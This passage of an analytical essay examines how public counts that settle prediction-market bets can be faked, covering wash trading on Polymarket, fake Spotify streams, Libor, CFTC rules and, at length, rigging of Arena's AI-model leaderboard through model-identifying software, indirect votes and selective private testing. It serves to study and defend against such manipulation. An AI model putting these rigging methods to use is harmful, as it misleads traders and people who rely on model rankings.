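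By one estimate, wash trading made up about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over roughly three years. The share reached almost 60% in one week of December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025, and was back to around 20% that October. Wash trading was most common in sports markets, at about 45% of volume, compared with about 17% in election markets.

Nobody can check these estimates against the owners' identities, and the algorithm may flag some firms that trade honestly at high speed. Such firms are less able to explain the swings over time, since honest trading would not usually go from half fake-looking to almost clean in a few months. The study did not accuse Polymarket of doing the trading itself. A more likely explanation is that many users expected Polymarket to issue its own crypto token and give more of it to its busiest traders, which would make trading volume worth money to them. Wash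 trades also cost almost nothing at the time, because Polymarket charged no trading fees and let people trade from anonymous wallets.

Fake volume doesn't affect how a market settles, and it need not move the price, because the same person is on both sides of the trade. It harms people who rely on the volume figure. They may think that a price reflects thousands of opinions when it reflects a few dozen, or that they will easily find a buyer when they want to sell. The small size of the weekly Spotify market that Struct tracked in June 2026 was visible in its figures, with one song showing 24 traders, 43 transactions and $930 in volume.

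The Columbia figures don't apply to Kalshi, which checks its customers' identities and charges fees, but they do matter for reported totals that combine the two platforms. The Fader cites a report that people wagered $25 billion on Polymarket and Kalshi in June 2026, up from less than $5 billion a year earlier. Even if a quarter of the later figure were fake and none of the earlier one, real betting would still have grown almost fourfold.

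## Settlement rules and market law as defences

A streaming service can withhold royalties on fake streams that it finds late. Kalshi, however, had already paid its winners when Spotify corrected the count for "Earrings", and under Kalshi's terms later corrections don't count. Exchanges write these terms and could write safer ones, though safer terms would have some drawbacks for the exchanges and their traders.

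### Changing how a contract settles

The simplest defence is for the exchange to wait before paying. Spotify removed the fake "Earrings" streams about two days after they appeared, so a week would have been long enough. Even if the whole $3 million traded in the June market had been waiting for payment, two weeks' interest at 5% a year would have come to less than $6,000. The exchange would probably lose more in fees, because traders would have to wait longer to bet their money again.

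Delaying settlement helps only if the contract pays on the revised figures. The platform's fraud team would then have the final say on who wins, so traders would be betting partly on how strict its filter is. Losing traders would have a reason to report the winning song. The contract would also need a deadline for revisions. Evidence that somebody had altered Tidal's logs came out two years after the plays, which is too long for an exchange to hold traders' money.

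An exchange can also make the gap larger by basing settlement on many days of data instead of one. Suppose the invented song is 500,000 streams behind the leader every day. As before, fake streams cost $0.002 each, and the trader has spent $1,000 on contracts that would pay $20,000.

| The contract pays if the song... | Fake streams needed | Total outlay | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads on one chosen day | 0.5 million | $2,000 | 10% |
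| Has the most streams over a week | 3.5 million | $8,000 | 40% |
| Leads on at least 16 of 30 days | 8 million | $17,000 | 85% |
| Has the most streams over 30 days | 15 million | $31,000 | none; it loses even when it works |

Longer periods also give the service more time to notice fake activity. They offer much less protection when two songs are nearly level over the whole month, because a small purchase of fake activity can still decide the result. Kalshi's June contract was weaker than any in the table because the faker could pick the easiest of 30 days.

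If a contract requires the same result from several sources, such as the charts of two streaming services, a faker has to get past the filters of each one. But even without fake activity, charts often disagree because the services have different listeners, so the contract may end without a clear answer. The exchange also has to choose its sources in advance. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) warned exchanges in March that a "consensus of yet-to-be-determined sources" may not be acceptable, according to *CFTC Issues Parallel Actions On Prediction Markets* (2026), a summary by the law firm Milbank.

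Position limits reduce the payoff from faking activity, but they also restrict the well-funded traders who might otherwise correct a manipulated price. A faker can get around the limits by betting on the same song through several similar contracts. In March, the CFTC asked the public how exchanges should add up positions across such contracts.

The last option is to refuse to list the contract, and Congress once did this for a whole type of public count, box-office receipts. In June 2010 the CFTC approved contracts on the opening-weekend takings of the film *Takers*. According to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), it reasoned that an independent company collected the figures and had an incentive to keep them accurate. The exchange had also barred studio employees who compiled the figures from trading. A month later Congress banned futures on box-office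 receipts, which joined onions as the only items on which exchanges may not offer futures. Nobody ever traded the *Takers* contracts.

When the CFTC decides whether to ban a contract, it now treats the chance that people would trade the same contract on a less supervised foreign exchange as a reason not to. This is a reasonable worry for popular contracts but a weaker one for a small daily chart contract, since a domestic ban would at least leave someone faking the chart activity with fewer people to bet against.

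### Libor

Long before anyone could bet on Spotify, banks distorted a public number for money: the London Interbank Offered Rate, or Libor. It estimated the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another. Each day a panel of banks reported their rates, and an administrator dropped the highest and lowest and averaged the rest. The result set payments on millions of contracts, including mortgages and business loans. *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) cites an estimate that these contracts covered $200 trillion.

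During the 2007–09 financial crisis, some banks reported low rates to look healthier than they were, and others did so because their traders held contracts that would gain from them. One trader wrote to the person who submitted the bank's rate that "we are very long 3m cash here in NY" and would like the setting "to be as low as possible".

Dropping the highest and lowest reports didn't prevent banks from moving the average with false ones. Suppose 16 banks report, and the administrator drops the top four and bottom four and averages the middle eight. A bank whose honest report of 5.32% would fall in the middle submits a very low number instead. That number is dropped, but the highest of the former bottom four, say 5.28%, moves into the average. The average falls by 0.04 ÷ 8, or 0.005 percentage points, which is worth $125,000 on a $10 billion position over three months. A false report cost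 nothing to make, so the expected penalty was the only financial deterrent.

By February 2017 the CFTC alone had fined dealers $5.29 billion for manipulating Libor and several other benchmarks. The main dollar version of Libor ended in June 2023, and most contracts moved to a rate calculated from actual overnight loans.

Stricter trimming might have helped, but the conference paper *Libor rate manipulation & optimal design* found that it also makes the gap between the published rate and the true one vary more. The paper's model supports auditing what banks actually pay to borrow, much as a streaming service has to check whether anyone was listening.

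In July 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members are national market regulators, published 19 principles for benchmarks. Under these principles, an administrator is responsible for the benchmark and should manage conflicts of interest, publish the method, consult users about major changes, and accept complaints and audits. The best-known principle is that a benchmark should be anchored in actual transactions, not just in a bank official's opinion.

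A streaming chart lacks some of what these principles call for. Spotify publishes its method only in outline, and it never agreed to administer a benchmark for Kalshi's customers. Kaito did choose to work with an exchange, though its mindshare formula changed twice before betting began. Basing a metric on transactions also protects a chart less than it protects a loan rate. A loan at a false rate costs somebody money, whereas a fake stream is recorded as a real transaction and costs a fraction of a cent.

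### How much manipulation should a benchmark tolerate?

Duffie and Dworczak worked out how an administrator should calculate a benchmark from trades when some traders want to distort it. The administrator sees the price *X* and size *s* of each trade and publishes a weighted sum:

benchmark = *f*(*s*₁)*X*₁ + *f*(*s*₂)*X*₂ + ... + *f*(*s*ₙ)*X*ₙ

The function *f* gives each trade a weight based on its size. The administrator chooses *f* to minimise the average value of (*Y* − benchmark)², where *Y* is the true value, which nobody observes directly. The weights must add up to one on average, so that the benchmark is not systematically too high or too low.

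Suppose a trader holds other contracts that gain *R* dollars for every dollar the benchmark rises. The trader buys *s* units at a price *z* dollars above their real value. This loses about *s* × *z* on the purchase and raises the benchmark by *f*(*s*) × *z*. Leaving aside penalties, the manipulation pays if

*R* × *f*(*s*) > *s*

Suppose the administrator gives each of ten trades a weight of one-tenth. A trader with *R* = 2,000 can pay a dollar too much for a single unit, raise the benchmark by 10 cents and gain $200. The administrator must therefore give small trades almost no weight. Duffie and Dworczak cite a report of oil traders who would sell a small amount cheaply to push down a published price, then buy shiploads at the lower price.

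Protecting a benchmark from manipulation can make it less accurate. Even if a small trade is as informative about the true value as a large one, the administrator has to give it less weight because it is cheaper to fake, and this wastes some honest information. Duffie and Dworczak's central result is that the most accurate benchmark usually allows some chance of manipulation. A benchmark that removes every incentive to cheat may not exist, and when it does, it typically discards too much information. The best weights rise with the size of a trade and then level off, so the traders with the most at stake can't dominate the benchmark with huge trades.

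Levelling off creates a new weakness if traders can split their orders. A trader who breaks one large trade into ten medium ones may get ten times the weight for the same loss. If the administrator can't detect or prevent splitting, the best choice is the volume-weighted average price, in which a trade's weight is its share of the total volume *V*. With *f*(*s*) = *s*/*V*, the size of the trade cancels out, and manipulation pays only if

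*R* > *V*

A trader with *R* = 2,000 would profit in a market with a volume of 1,000 units and lose in one with 5,000. The published version, *Robust benchmark design* (2021), also shows that a rule of this kind resists one form of collusion. A benchmark is therefore vulnerable to manipulation when the bets that depend on it are large compared with the market it measures, as Libor's were. Remedies include averaging over a longer period and using more kinds of trades, as Duffie and Dworczak recommend in the World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014).

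A streaming chart gives every play the same weight, and each play costs almost nothing, which is close to the worst case in the model. A service could make the weights level off by counting only the first few plays from each account. The faker would then split the plays among more accounts, which is a Sybil attack, so the cap works only if accounts are expensive.

The model doesn't fully fit event contracts, because its traders gain a little for every small movement in the benchmark, while an event contract pays only when the count passes a line. An exchange could still compare the money at stake with the cost of moving the count. Zhang (2019) proposes an index to identify contract markets that are easy to manipulate, using data that regulators already have. Even a crude comparison would have raised concern about "Earrings", since one trader could hold up to $25,000 of contracts before Kalshi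 might start asking questions, while the streams would have cost about $1,000 at the invented price.

### What American exchanges may list

The Commodity Exchange Act, the main American law on futures and similar contracts, already requires something like this comparison. Under its Core Principle 3, an exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". But the exchange judges this itself when it certifies a new contract, and trading can start one business day later. Milbank reports that exchanges listed about five event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020 and certified about 1,600 in 2025, or more than six per working day. The CFTC can suspend a contract while it pursues a claim that the certification was false, but it can't examine every new contract closely.

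In March 2026 the CFTC's staff told exchanges that their filings should identify the data source and assess how reliable, objective and resistant to manipulation it is. The staff also singled out contracts that depend on one person or a small group, such as a bet on whether a player will get injured. A chart that appears safe by this standard because it depends on millions of listeners can still be manipulated if one person can pose as 100,000 of them.

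For sports, the staff encouraged exchanges to consult the league before listing a contract, share information with those who monitor its games and use its official data to settle the contract. Under a similar arrangement with streaming services, Spotify could tell an exchange which results were still under review, and the exchange could tell Spotify which songs had attracted unusual bets. But so far, Spotify has distanced itself from the exchanges.

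On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a rule on which event contracts it may ban as contrary to the public interest. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) describes a two-step test. The CFTC first asks whether a contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal conduct. If it does, the CFTC weighs benefits such as hedging against the risks of manipulation and insider trading. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication.

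The rule probably won't apply to music chart contracts. According to Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, a contract involves one of the five listed activities only if something that happens in that activity decides the payout. Chart contracts pay according to how often people play songs, which isn't a listed activity. In the June proposal, the CFTC planned to ask whether a contract's settlement criteria were clear, objective and publicly verifiable, but only if the contract involved a listed activity. Core Principle 3 and the exchange's own judgement would still apply to chart contracts.

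On 3 December the CFTC also proposed limits on advertising, undisclosed promotion by influencers and betting with credit cards. A rule of 23 November is more useful against fakers. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that exchanges must collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027. This should make it harder for one person to evade position limits by using several accounts, although it won't stop someone from borrowing a friend's account.

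The CFTC is also defending its authority against states that treat event contracts as gambling. In October it proposed rules codifying its authority over sports, politics and culture contracts, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. If it succeeds, a state worried about bets on charts couldn't ban them on its own. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, accuses industry-friendly regulators of misapplying the law and creating red tape for themselves.

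### Bots, real bids and paid listeners

The Commodity Exchange Act also prohibits manipulation and fraud by traders. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 makes it illegal to intentionally or recklessly use a deceptive device in connection with a contract of this kind. Using bots to win a chart contract fits this rule well, because the fake streams lead Spotify and its chart's readers to believe that people chose the song, and the faker's purpose is to collect on the bet. Prosecutors would still have to link the person who sent the streams to the person who held the contracts, and show that they intended to deceive or were reckless.

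Price manipulation would be harder to prove than fraud, which doesn't require an artificial price. For manipulation, the government traditionally has to show that the accused could influence the price, that the price was artificial, and that the accused caused the artificial price and intended to. A faker could argue that the contract depended only on what Spotify's chart showed, and that the one-dollar payout was correct because the chart did show the song in first place. This argument is clever but unattractive, since the faker is relying on their own deception.

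The 2018 ruling in *CFTC v. Wilson* shows why it matters that the streams are fake. The trading firm DRW, founded by Donald Wilson, held interest-rate contracts whose daily settlement price depended on bids in the last minutes of trading. In 2011 DRW repeatedly placed high bids during those minutes, which raised the settlement price and the payments it received. The CFTC called this manipulation. Judge Richard Sullivan disagreed, because anyone could have accepted the bids and DRW believed the contracts were worth at least what it offered. He ruled that wanting to affect the price was not enough to make it artificial.

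DRW risked having to buy at the price it bid, whereas a fake stream carries no such risk and reflects no opinion about the song. The ruling therefore does little to protect someone who fakes streams. The court also interpreted provisions older than Rule 180.1, so the CFTC might now have a broader case even against some traders who use real bids.

Paying real people to play a song falls between the two, and no court appears to have decided how the law applies to a chart contract. Suppose a trader buys contracts on a song and then pays 100,000 people to stream it five times each. Every play comes from a person, and record companies have long used discounts and free gifts to sell singles. But the listeners are streaming for money, and the trader, unlike DRW, need not believe that the song deserves its chart position.

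Whether the payments were secret would probably matter a lot. If the trader publicly offered a dollar to anyone who streamed the song that evening, other traders and Spotify would know why its count was rising, so it would be hard to say who was deceived. Secret payments look more like payola, which Congress had to pass a specific law to ban. A payment could also break Spotify's rules without being market fraud. In practice, paying people may be too expensive, since the hypothetical scheme loses money if each of its 100,000 listeners costs more than 19 cents.

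### Kalshi's action against George Santos

Exchanges can punish conduct that the law may not reach, and some ban much more trading on private information than the law does. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that federal law does not generally forbid trading commodities on private information. For example, an oil producer may trade on what it knows about its own supplies. Trading becomes illegal when the trader obtains or uses the information deceptively, in breach of a duty to whoever supplied it.

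Kalshi's action against the former congressman George Santos relied on several of these wider rules. Rule 5.17(z) bars members from trading on an event whose outcome they can influence, whether or not they use that influence. Santos broke this rule by placing a series of large trades between 2 and 25 February 2026 on his own attendance at the State of the Union address. Although he controlled the outcome, the manipulation Kalshi described was of the price. It found that he made public statements, some false or misleading, to move the prices of the "yes" and "no" contracts he meant to buy, and that the prices did move.

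Rule 5.17(z) would simplify a chart case, because Kalshi would not have to prove that anyone had been deceived. But read literally, it would cover every Spotify user who bets on a chart, since each can add a few plays, so Kalshi would have to decide how much influence is too much. Another Kalshi rule bars employees of the organisation that supplies the result from trading, which for a chart contract would mean Spotify's staff.

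The size of the fine also matters. Santos had to pay about four times his profit. If a trader kept the profit and paid a fine of that size, cheating would stop being worthwhile once the chance of punishment passed one in four. The chance is probably lower for someone who fakes chart activity, because the contract does not name a suspect. Kalshi can also punish only its own members, so it could ban the person who placed the bet but not an accomplice who ran the bots.

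The CFTC has been willing to let exchanges act first. In February 2026 its enforcement division drew attention to two cases that Kalshi had resolved itself, both about misuse of private information. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* lists the practices the division said it could also pursue, including fraud, manipulation and wash sales. As of early December 2026, neither the CFTC nor Kalshi appears to have announced a case about a manipulated online count.

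### Who should carry the risk

The exchanges argue that their markets make cheating easier to catch. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, says that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). The exchange has a record of every bet, and rival traders look for anything odd because their own money is at stake.

The "Earrings" case supports part of this argument. Caleb Davies noticed the jump within a day and told Kalshi, but the exchange still paid the winners. Either the contract paid out before even a very alert trader could complain, or his warning was not enough to stop the payment. Kalshi also can't tell from its record of bets who sent the streams. Rival traders can help detect suspicious activity, but they protect the money only if the contract leaves time to investigate before it pays.

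Spotify told Gil that all streaming services face "ever-changing stream manipulation" and called its own detection "best in class". Its position that it already does its part seems fair, since it did not create the contracts, gains nothing from them and bears some of the cost. It could still help at little expense by marking its daily charts as provisional and publishing a final version a few days later, so that exchanges wanting reliable results could wait for that version.

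Some members of Congress would rather ban the riskier contracts. In March 2026 Senator Chris Murphy promoted the BETS OFF Act (Banning Event Trading on Sensitive Operations and Federal Functions). He argued that people in the White House were making money from knowing when the United States would go to war. The bill would ban bets on government actions, terrorism, war and assassination, and on events where "an individual knows or controls the outcome". The last category targets bets such as who will win an Oscar or a season of *Survivor*.

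It is unclear whether the category would include music charts. No individual normally controls a chart, but somebody at Spotify may know the result before the company publishes it. Somebody may also know official unemployment figures before they are published, so a reading broad enough to cover charts could also ban contracts that businesses use to manage real risks. A narrower reading would leave out the contract on "Earrings", whose weakness was that an outsider could change the result.

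Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill. Unless both pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

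## Rankings of AI models decided by public votes

Polymarket also sells contracts on which company has the best AI model and settles many of them using Arena's public ranking. Like Spotify's charts, the ranking is based on a count that the public can add to. Rigging it takes more than repeated clicks, though, because voters don't know which model they are voting for.

### From a vote to a score

Arena began as Chatbot Arena, a project by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies for investors, counted more than 3.5 million votes on over 400 models by September 2025. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models in its text ranking alone.

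In each comparison, called a battle, a visitor types a question and the site shows two models' answers side by side without names. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals which models wrote them.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks sports players. It gives every AI model a score, and the difference between two scores determines how often one should beat the other:

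chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

Arena fits all the scores together, choosing the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. A model 400 points ahead of its opponent should win ten battles for each one it loses.

Suppose a model has won 5,000 of 10,000 battles against opponents with the same score. If someone adds 100 fake wins, the model's odds of winning rise from 5,000:5,000 to 5,100:5,000, and its score rises by 400 × log₁₀(5,100 / 5,000), or about 3.4 points. This change is small, but the leaders' scores are close together.

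| Ranking and date in 2026 | First | Second | Gap in points | Unearned wins that close the gap in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 6 September | 1,507 | 1,505 | 2 | 58 |
| Text, 18 November | 1,526 | 1,521 | 5 | 146 |
| Text, 22 November | 1,527 | 1,520 | 7 | 206 |
| Software and IT questions, 22 November | 1,549 | 1,548 | 1 | 29 |

The September scores come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly digest of Arena's results, and the other scores come from Arena itself. Real top-ranked models often have more votes than the model in the example. The first-place model on 6 September had 27,189, so lowering its score by two points would have taken about 157 unearned losses, if it had won about half its battles.

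A leader seven points ahead should beat the runner-up in about 51 of 100 battles. In September the margins of error were 5 points for the leader and 4 for the runner-up, which together exceeded the gap between them. In the week to 22 November, according to IT之家, the models ranked seventh to tenth were within two points of one another.

### What depends on first place

Arena's ranks influence the press, the AI industry and academic research, according to Singh, Nan and colleagues, whose criticism of the site is discussed below. A developer can also show a high rank to investors. The amount of money a high rank brings in is hard to estimate. Luca compared Yelp ratings with restaurants' revenue, but no similar study seems to link Arena ranks to an AI company's sales or funding.

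Polymarket's contract *Best AI model on June 20* pays out according to the rank column of Arena's overall text ranking at noon Eastern time that day. If two models share a rank, the one with the higher score wins, counting decimals that the page may round off. If they are still tied, the name that comes first alphabetically wins, so "claude-opus-4-6" would beat "claude-opus-4-6-thinking". If the page is down at noon, Polymarket waits until it is back.

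The tie-break weakens a sensible precaution in Arena's rankings. The published ranks allow for the margin of error, so two models can share a rank when the votes don't show a clear difference between them. Someone who uses fake votes to add a point to a model's score may win the contract without changing its rank. Averaging the scores over several weeks would make this harder, as it would for a music chart.

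Only 105 people traded the June 20 contract, for a total of $8,000, so there was little to win. According to Polymarket, about $1.9 million had been traded on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June. Manipulating the ranking once could pay off on both contracts if the effect lasted long enough.

Polymarket has also offered two versions of the same question. Arena can calculate scores with "style control", which adjusts for things like an answer's length and formatting. For 30 September 2025, one contract used the adjusted scores and drew $21,000 in trading, and another used the unadjusted scores and drew $135,000. In principle, a different company could have had the best model under each contract at noon that day.

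Traders can also bet on a new model's first score. In June 2026, four contracts depended on whether the next model in Anthropic's Claude Mythos series would enter the ranking with at least 1,520, 1,530, 1,540 or 1,550 points. Together they drew about $500,000. Only the first two paid out, so the score was at least 1,530 but below 1,540.

A model's first score rests on few votes. In spring 2025, Arena announced the score of a model it had tested before release once the model had 2,000 votes. If the model had won half of those, 59 unearned wins would add 10 points to its score, the gap between neighbouring contracts. An outsider would have trouble casting those votes because the model is not yet on sale and its answers are unfamiliar, but someone who works on the model would find it much easier.

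### Two simulations of vote rigging

Arena's first defence is to hide from voters which model wrote each answer. In January 2025, two groups of researchers showed that software could get round it. Both groups worked on copies of Arena's past votes, not on the live site.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) is by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, some of whom also co-wrote the paper that introduced Chatbot Arena. They trained simple software on sample answers from 22 models to recognise each model's habits of wording. For most models, it identified the chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. An attacker with such software could start many battles, vote for the chosen model whenever it appeared, and otherwise not vote.

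They then simulated this attack on about 1.7 million past votes, recalculating the ranking after every 1,000 battles.

| Starting place | Votes the model already had | Fake votes needed to reach first | Battles needed to cast them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3 | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| 4 | 19,307 | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| 5 | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |

An attacker needs few fake votes but many battles, because the chosen model appears in only about one battle in 65. Raising a model from second place takes 45,000 battles, while Arena's text ranking gained about 50,000 votes in total between 18 and 22 November 2026. Spreading the battles over months would hide them better, but the rankings would keep changing in the meantime. Arena now ranks over 400 models instead of 129, so each appears less often on average, although the site shows the best models more often than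 the rest.

The number of fake votes is probably also too low. The simulation assumes that the software makes mistakes 5% of the time in both directions. If the chosen model appears in one battle in 65, a 5% false alarm rate produces more than three false matches for every real one, the same base-rate problem that affects bot detectors. The totals in the table match the number of battles that included the chosen model, so they seem to leave out the votes cast on false matches. Those votes would help other models more or less at random, which would do little harm to the attack but would give the site many more odd votes to notice.

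Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can raise a model's ranking even by voting in battles that don't include it. Arena fits all the scores together, so a vote on any battle slightly shifts the other models' scores. If a close rival loses to some third model, the rival's score falls and the chosen model may pass it. In tests on past votes covering 129 models, 20,000 votes rigged this way raised the chosen models by about 10 places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only in the chosen model's own battles.

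Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes can improve a rank, but most of their tests used 20,000. The chosen models were also older and started at around 92nd place, so the results don't show how many votes it takes to reach first. In a more realistic trial with 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and software that named the right model 79% of the time, the stronger version of the attack gained about five places. In a separate test, the attacker lost only about one place after 100,000 votes by other people.

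### What defences cost an attacker

In August 2024, Huang, Nasr and colleagues told Arena about the weakness, and Min and colleagues did the same in September. The site already had bot protection, limits on voting speed and checks for suspicious voters, and it discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. By January 2025 it was also adding a login and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for bots. Arena told Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

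The cost of an attack is much like the faker's sum for streams:

cost = accounts needed × price of an account + actions × price of an action + cost of the recognition software

With no defences, almost the whole cost is the software, which Huang, Nasr and colleagues priced at $440. The costs below are for 45,000 battles under different defences, assuming $1 per account and $0.002 to get past each CAPTCHA.

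| Defence | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|
| None | $440 |
| A CAPTCHA for every battle | $530 |
| At most 100 battles per account | $890 |
| At most 10 battles per account | $4,940 |
| Arena ignores repeated questions | about $99,000 |

The account and CAPTCHA prices are invented. The last row uses the researchers' estimate of $2.20 per battle, which assumes that the attacker must prepare the software again for every question. That estimate is probably far too high. Min and colleagues' software also worked on questions it had not seen, so an attacker may need to prepare it only once. In that case, limiting each account matters most.

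A site can also look for unusual voting patterns. Huang, Nasr and colleagues compared each user's choices with the pattern expected from honest voters. This caught crude attackers but missed those who followed the public ranking whenever the model they were targeting was absent. The researchers suggested showing users slightly altered scores to expose anyone who copied them. Larger alterations catch more attackers but also distort the ranking more, which would be a particular problem on a site where a fraction of a point can decide bets.

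Min and colleagues tried discarding votes in which the weaker model won although the scores made that unlikely. Even their strictest filter only cut the attackers' gain from nine or ten places to six or seven. The filter would also remove honest votes. If people prefer the weaker model's answers in a quarter of its battles with a stronger one, deleting all those votes makes the stronger model appear to win every time.

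Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough money could hire many people to cast votes that look legitimate. The realistic aim for defenders is to make such an attack cost more than first place is worth, which gets harder as the contracts grow.

### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can be fragile even without an attacker. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In a public set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough to swap the top two models, both preview versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.

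In both votes, one of the two leading models had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such losses have a large effect on a Bradley-Terry score. If a model is expected to win 90% of its battles against some opponent, a loss moves its score about nine times as far as a win does.

This result is less alarming than it sounds because the researchers searched the whole set for the most damaging votes, while an attacker can't delete other people's votes or choose which models are compared. The two leading models were also practically tied, so the sensible conclusion is that the votes weren't enough to show which was better. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that random changes, by contrast, hardly affected the order.

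On the same votes, their own search had to remove five votes, reverse three or add nine to change the leader. These numbers probably differ from the earlier figure of two because of the search method or the treatment of ties. They then applied a stricter test, in which one model passes another only if the two models' margins of error no longer overlap. Meeting this test took about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. A contract that paid only on a clear lead would therefore be safer, although with gaps like those of 2026 it might often have no winner.

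### The Reddit claim

In early 2025, somebody claimed on Reddit to have swung votes on the live site to win bets on Polymarket. The post, which has since been removed, described the method in detail. Commenters put the profit at $10,000 or $15,000, and one said it came from two markets. The poster also suspected that companies such as Google were doing the same. An account in the name of Logan Kilpatrick, who works at Google, replied that Google was not.

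Arena replied that its protections were more than strong enough to stop a simple script and that the author might not have noticed the site filtering out the votes. It said it would release a test showing that this kind of attack fails. It is unclear whether Arena released that test.

The writer Gwern, who joined the discussion, was not convinced. Arena listed its defences but did not say that it had blocked this attack, although the post gave enough detail to find the votes. In Gwern's experience, an organisation that reacts this way to news of a hack has usually been hacked.

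The objection is fair, but it is weak proof. Arena may have answered before checking its records, and explaining exactly which votes it discarded would help the next attacker. Winning the bets also proves little, because a strong model will often win whether or not the bettor's votes for it counted. Arena's records could settle the question, but outsiders can't see them.

### Private tests with real votes

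A company can also rise in the rankings without fake votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million battles and found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Arena under code names and could then publish the best one. Meta had 27 such versions on the main site shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose AI models Arena also ranks, and they disclose this.

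The method works partly through luck. Suppose Meta's 27 versions had been identical and each had received 3,000 votes. Each score would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of the 27 would be about 13 points too high on average. That is nearly twice the lead Google's top model had in November 2026, although the second-place model was also Google's.

Singh, Nan and colleagues tried a small version of this on the live site. They submitted the same Cohere model under two names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine in between. They also simulated testing many versions, but their paper gives inconsistent estimates of the benefit, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

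Arena replied that these simulated gains depended on how much variation between versions the researchers had assumed. It estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each add about 11 points, and that this advantage shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped.

Both sides have a point. An overlap shows that the 17-point difference could be chance, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from that chance. In the example with 27 identical versions, another 27,000 honest votes would shrink the 13-point bonus to a little over one point. Until then the model would keep its higher rank, probably during the weeks when the press was writing about its release. Arena promised to mark such scores as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived, if the company had tested more than 10 models at once. The label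 is useful, but it would not apply to a company that tested exactly 10.

Real versions also differ from one another. Picking the one voters like best improves the score for a legitimate reason, and Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good. But voters may like a version for its tone or formatting, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* warns that nothing guarantees customers get the version that was ranked.

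Singh, Nan and colleagues also describe private testing as an unstated privilege for a few companies. Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. The researchers found no academic lab testing privately. Even a policy formally open to everyone may mainly help companies that know about it and have many versions to test.

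More battles also bring more data. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. Arena objected that open models received 40.9% by its own count. Much of the gap arises because the 29.7% excludes fully open-source models, which received another 8.9%, for a total of 38.6%.

Arena data may help a company train models that suit Arena's voters. In one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning material from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a test resembling Arena from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that the test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it doesn't show what would happen with human voters.

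A bot detector would miss all of this, because every vote comes from a person who prefers one answer to another. The practice is closer to Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional variant of Goodhart's law, in which the highest score is partly luck, except that a company can now get more chances at a lucky score by testing more versions. Singh, Nan and colleagues proposed a limit of three private versions at a time and a ban on withdrawing scores. These rules would work without proof of bad intent.

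### Arena in late 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have documented a successful rigging of Arena's live ranking. This is mildly reassuring, given how many people have looked for weaknesses, but outsiders would see little evidence of a careful attack, and Arena holds most of the votes that could reveal one.

Arena's home page invites visitors to sign up for a free account, though it is unclear whether every vote now requires one. Accounts help the site limit and compare voters, but an attacker can get them at little expense.

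The site has also expanded beyond text to images, video, web design and AI agents. Narrower rankings usually rest on fewer votes. In November, the software category had 3.1 million votes, compared with 9.2 million overall, and the leader was one point ahead. Arena can also change how it calculates a score. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it did so on 30 September for one measure in its ranking of agents. Such changes can affect anyone who has bet on a ranking, as with Kaito's mindshare.

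### Tests without an open vote

Most other tests of AI models give every model the same questions and score the answers. The public doesn't vote, so a Sybil attack can't change the scores. The scores can still be misleading if the questions are public, because the models may have been trained on them. Some testers therefore keep the questions private.

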